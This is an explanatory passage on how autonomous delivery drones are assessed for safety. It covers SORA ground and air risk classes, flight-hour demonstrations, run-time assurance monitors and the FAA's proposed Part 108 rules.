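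The old records must also be detailed enough to reuse. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that either allows a driverless car's next move or intervenes. Their sample log has 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A simpler log would record these only as four failures. On the delivery drone, the same entry might mean late parcels from needless interventions or landings on people from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors with only the simpler log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to interpret it cautiously.

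## How a drone is approved when its list of failures is incomplete

Regulators have to decide whether a new drone may fly before flight records can show that it is safe, and no analysis can list everything that might go wrong with it. One way to decide without a complete list is to estimate how often the drone could go out of control for any reason, and how many people would be in its path.

### Loss of control, whatever the cause

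The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a ten-step method for assessing the risk of a planned drone operation. It was developed by the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation regulators, whose SORA working group also included staff from Amazon, DJI and Wing. JARUS published the current version, 2.5, as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). European operators follow the adapted text in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

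EASA defines loss of control as a situation whose outcome "highly relies on providence" or that no contingency procedure can handle. A drone is out of control if it leaves its permitted airspace or ends its flight in an unplanned emergency shutdown. If the delivery drone's motors stop in the air, that counts as loss of control whether the cause was a wet laser, a strip of wrapping or something nobody has thought of. The definition fits the two drones at Tolleson less well, because they were on their planned routes until they hit the crane.

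SORA's target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have no part in the operation. JARUS chose this figure to match the risk that piloted aviation poses to bystanders. SORA counts only deaths, so it excludes injuries such as a propeller cutting a customer's hand. Because the target is a rate per flight hour, it also doesn't limit the total number of deaths. At one death per million flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 drones that each fly ten hours a day would kill someone about every 100 days.

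### One delivery flight

Suppose the delivery drone is two metres across, has a top speed of 30 metres per second and flies at up to 120 metres over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. The operator first works out the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on the highest population density anywhere beneath the flight volume or in a buffer around it. The buffer is normally at least as wide as the flight volume is high, so here it would be at least 120 metres. The class for this flight is 6. A single city block with more than 5,000 people per square kilometre under the route would raise it to 7.

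The operator can lower the class by reducing the harm a crash would do. Each point off the class represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. A parachute of medium robustness lowers the class by one point. Robustness combines how well a safeguard works with how good the evidence for it is. Sheltering lowers the class by another point if the drone wouldn't break through a roof and most of the people below are indoors.

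The air risk class, from a to d, reflects how often the drone would meet piloted aircraft. Low uncontrolled airspace over a town is normally class c. The operator may be able to lower this to b, for example by flying only at times when local air traffic is light. The two classes together give the Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), the six-level scale on which the delivery drone has so far been at level V:

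| Version of the flight | Ground risk | Air risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 6 | c | V |
| Parachute | 5 | c | IV |
| Parachute and sheltering | 4 | c | IV |
| Parachute and sheltering, lighter air traffic | 4 | b | III |

Sheltering makes no difference in the third row because the risk of meeting another aircraft now sets the level. The parachute is useful whatever stopped the motors, but the operator needs evidence that it opens reliably at the heights where the drone flies.

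The operator also has to consider a flyaway. Under SORA, this means assessing the surrounding area out to the distance the drone could cover in three minutes at top speed, which is 5.4 kilometres here. At level III, the drone would need medium containment to fly within a kilometre of a crowd of 40,000 to 400,000 people, such as a full stadium. Medium containment requires that no single failure can carry the drone beyond its buffer, and a separate device that ends the flight would be one way to comply. At level IV, low containment would be enough, because the drone would already have to meet a stricter standard for staying under control.

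Some operators think SORA is too pessimistic about flyaways. According to DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025), a Dutch operators' association found only one flyaway in its flight logs from 2011 to 2023. DJI estimated that its enterprise drones had a 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ chance of leaving the operational volume. If the device that ends the flight fails one time in ten, the chance of a flyaway falls to 1.75 × 10⁻⁶. The association and DJI both have an interest in lighter rules. A single event is also weak evidence, since the true rate could easily be about five times the rate in the logs. The association credits trained pilots with regaining control before a flyaway began, which an autonomous drone would need software to do.

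### A list of safeguards instead of causes

The assurance level determines how thoroughly the operator must show that the operation meets 17 safety objectives. One objective is that the designer considered system safety and reliability, and an FHA or fault tree would be part of the evidence for it. Operators don't have to demonstrate this objective at levels I and II, though there is extra guidance for novel designs at level II. They must demonstrate it with low robustness at level III, medium at IV and high at V and VI. SORA therefore requires less failure analysis for low-risk flights but still requires it for a drone over a city.

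The 17 objectives are based on what has kept drones safe in the past, and that list could have gaps too. Six concern the remote crew or human error. None is specifically about bad decisions by the drone itself, although the general objective on safe design could cover them. JARUS states that the method applies to all levels of automation, but EASA left that sentence out of the corresponding passage. For a drone that chooses its own landing spot, the calculation of who is underneath is better supported than the list of safeguards.

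### Flight hours in place of analysis

Operators and manufacturers can replace part of the paperwork with logged flights. The FAA has certified some small drones largely on the basis of such flights, and EASA accepts them for several safety objectives at the lower levels. The required flight hours are calculated with the rule of three, which gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below the target if no failures occur during the test.

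| Level | Usual evidence about the design | Failure-free hours | Loss-of-control rate supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Designer's statement | 30 | Below 1 in 10 hours |
| II | Designer's statement | 300 | Below 1 in 100 hours |
| III | Designer's statement | 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 hours |
| IV | Design verification report from EASA | Not considered feasible | |
| V and VI | Type certificate from EASA | Not considered feasible | |

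If the pattern continued, level IV would take 30,000 hours and level V 300,000. Ten test drones, each flying ten hours a day, would log 3,000 hours in a month but would need more than eight years to log 300,000.

Even level III is a modest standard, since the fleet of 1,000 drones could lose control ten times a day and still meet it. The safety of the people below therefore depends heavily on the parachute and on how few of them are exposed. Yet a drone that loses control only three times in 10,000 hours, well within the limit, has a 59% chance of failing the test by losing control at least once in 3,000 hours.

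The demonstration can reveal failures that nobody predicted. A loose connector, a software error and a badly written checklist will all show up if they are common enough. The test will miss most rare triggers. For example, a combination of wind and wrapping that occurs once in 10,000 hours has only a 26% chance of appearing. The hours count only if the test flights covered the full range of conditions in which the operator intends to fly, with the same procedures and maintenance. The designer must also confirm that later changes to the drone don't undermine the result.

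EASA also lets operators build up hours in service. An operator at level II might start over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre, then move to areas with up to 5,000 after 3,000 hours without a loss of control. The operator must first show that the denser area brings no new hazards, or that it has addressed them through tests or analysis. For the delivery drone, the operator would have to consider overhead cables, cranes and children in gardens, and its list of hazards could again be incomplete. Deliberately causing failures during test flights could help, but regulators are still working out how much credit to give for it.

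### A monitor that can take over

Run-time assurance provides on-board protection by pairing a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, such as a trained landing network, with a simpler monitor that engineers can check thoroughly. The controller flies the drone while the monitor's measurements stay within set limits. If one crosses its limit, the monitor overrides the controller and starts a recovery action.

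Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, propose a monitor of this kind on separate hardware, so that it would keep working if the main software froze. Its rules are short enough to fit in a table:

| Switching condition | Recovery action |
|---|---|
| A motor's speed differs too much from the commanded speed | Limit the drone's speed |
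| Battery voltage falls to a critical value | Limit the drone's speed |
| Satellite positioning becomes too imprecise | Land |
| The radio link is silent for too long or too weak | Return to base |

The monitor doesn't need to know why a motor has slowed down. But it would not detect a trampoline, a washing line or a crane, because none of its rules depends on what is around the drone. Engineers could add a rule about obstacles, but the monitor would then need a sensor that can detect them. If it used the delivery drone's three lasers, the same strip of wrapping could mislead both the landing software and the monitor.

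The monitor also has to act in time. Giacomossi and colleagues calculate how long a six-rotor drone has after a motor fault before it tilts too far to recover:

time available = √(2 × largest recoverable tilt ÷ angular acceleration)

They put the largest recoverable tilt at 30 degrees, or 0.52 radians. Their example drone, accelerating at 120 radians per second squared, would reach that tilt in 93 milliseconds. They allow 50 milliseconds to detect the fault and 50 to respond, so by their figures the monitor would be 7 milliseconds late. They give the available time as a range of 80 to 150 milliseconds and treat 100 as a target to check on real hardware. The formula also overstates the available time, because at 30 degrees the drone is already rotating at more than 600 degrees per second and will keep tilting.

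For an obstacle, the switching condition is a distance. A drone flying at speed *v*, with a reaction time *t* and a braking deceleration *a*, needs

*vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

to stop. At 30 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking at 5 metres per second squared, that is 15 + 90 = 105 metres. A sensor that detects a cable only at 20 metres would be too late. The drone would have to fly at less than 12 metres per second for the monitor to work, so the sensor's range limits how fast the drone can safely fly.

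A monitor with very cautious limits would switch to a recovery action too early, and the drone would keep abandoning deliveries. Each recovery action also has its own dangers. For example, landing is a good response to poor positioning when the drone is over a field, but not when it is over a motorway.

### Airliner targets on a drone swarm

Giacomossi and colleagues designed their monitor for a swarm of search-and-rescue drones over a sparsely populated area, which they place at level IV. They took their probability targets from the severity classes used for airliners. They class a collision involving several drones as catastrophic, although nobody is on board, so its probability must stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour. They class the uncontrolled crash of one drone as hazardous, which sets the limit at 10⁻⁷ per hour.

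SORA doesn't require this. The pattern of flight hours implies a loss-of-control rate of about 10⁻⁴ at level IV, which is a thousand times looser. Even at level V, EASA's limit for a failure that destroys the drone but probably kills nobody is 10⁻⁵. Giacomossi and colleagues argue that a drone out of control could leave its area and threaten other aircraft, but SORA already covers that risk through containment, where the numerical limits are 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴ per hour. A respondent to an EASA consultation pointed out that a loss of control isn't always catastrophic, for instance over ground the operator has kept clear. A stricter target does no harm in itself, but it can make a design look safer than the evidence supports.

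The calculation behind the 10⁻⁷ is short. If the flight computer fails at 10⁻⁴ per hour, the monitor catches a share *C* of those failures, and the monitor itself fails undetected at 10⁻⁸ per hour, then

crash rate ≈ 10⁻⁴ × (1 − *C*) + 10⁻⁸

This stays below 10⁻⁷ only if *C* is above 0.9991, so the monitor may miss no more than nine failures in 10,000. Giacomossi and colleagues present 0.9991 as a requirement that engineers would have to verify by injecting faults. They did not build or test the monitor. By the rule of three, about 3,300 injected faults with no misses would be enough, which is practical on a test bench. The result would hold only for the kinds of fault the testers thought to inject.

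The formula also has no term for crashes that begin with a motor, a battery or a misjudged obstacle. It assumes that the monitor shares nothing important with the computers it watches, although the paper acknowledges that a common power supply or clock could break this assumption. A shared cause that occurred once in ten million hours would use up the whole allowance.

After the monitor catches a fault, the drone may take ten minutes to fly home, and the chance of a second failure on the way is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. The paper wrongly describes this as below the hazardous threshold, when it is 170 times the threshold of 10⁻⁷. The paper's conclusion still holds for flight-computer faults, because a second failure matters only after a first one, and multiplying by the 10⁻⁴ rate of first failures gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The paper gives a sensible specification for a monitor, but it doesn't provide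 evidence that a drone built this way would crash less than once in ten million hours.

### Learning while the fleet is flying

An onboard monitor protects one drone for a fraction of a second at a time. NASA's concept of in-time safety management extends monitoring to whole operations. Operators would collect data during flights, assess whether risk is rising, and act before an accident happens.

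A rule that pauses launches whenever a drone's data ends unexpectedly would have saved the second drone at Tolleson, even if no one had known about the crane. The rule would also cause false alarms. If one flight in 1,000 briefly lost its data link, a fleet making 6,000 flights a day would stop about six times a day, and staff might start to override the rule.

Analysts also have to add new failures to the hazard analysis, which can take longer. After the cable strike in Waco, for example, an analyst could have added "cable above the delivery site" to the climb phase and checked whether the existing safeguards were enough. SORA requires operators to have procedures for reporting occurrences, but a report is useful only if someone changes the design or operation in response.

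In-time monitoring can only detect risks that appear in the data the operator chooses to record. If the operator logs battery voltage and motor speed but not distance from overhead cables, a fleet could have hundreds of near misses with cables without the data showing any rise in risk. Monitoring is still a promising way to shorten the delay between a failure and the response. The crashes support the case for faster feedback, but they aren't enough to estimate how many accidents it would prevent.

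### Part 108 and the objection from pilots

In the United States, the FAA's proposed Part 108 would set standing rules for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, most of which now need individual approval. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress gave it 16 months to issue the final rule. The White House's regulatory review office received the final text on 10 July 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*), but the FAA missed the 7 December deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

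Under the proposal, a manufacturer would declare that its drone meets industry standards accepted by the FAA, instead of obtaining a type certificate, so the depth of the failure analysis would depend largely on those standards. Operators with larger or riskier operations would also need a safety management system, which includes identifying hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. These operators would therefore do much of the continuing search for failures. They see the gardens and cables where their drones fly but may know little about the software.

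The most disputed part would sometimes require piloted aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, for the controlled airspace around busier airports, and for flights over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened comments on this part in January 2026, and the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the agency's planning for how drones and piloted aircraft will communicate and avoid collisions.

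The Tolleson collisions gave pilots' groups an argument against the change. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association called them evidence of a systemic problem, and a pilot may reasonably ask why a drone that flew into a stationary crane should have priority over a moving aeroplane. A drone might detect an aircraft more easily than a crane's open metal framework, but it has to rely on its own sensors to detect either a crane or an aeroplane without a transmitter.

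If the drone has priority, the pilot of the other aircraft must avoid the collision, and may be no better able to do so. A light aeroplane flying at 50 metres per second and a drone flying towards it at 30 would close a one-kilometre gap in 12.5 seconds, and in that time the pilot would have to spot an object two metres across. Requiring every aircraft in the area to broadcast its position would protect both aircraft better than a right-of-way rule, but owners would have to pay for the equipment, and the broadcasts would not help the drone avoid cranes.
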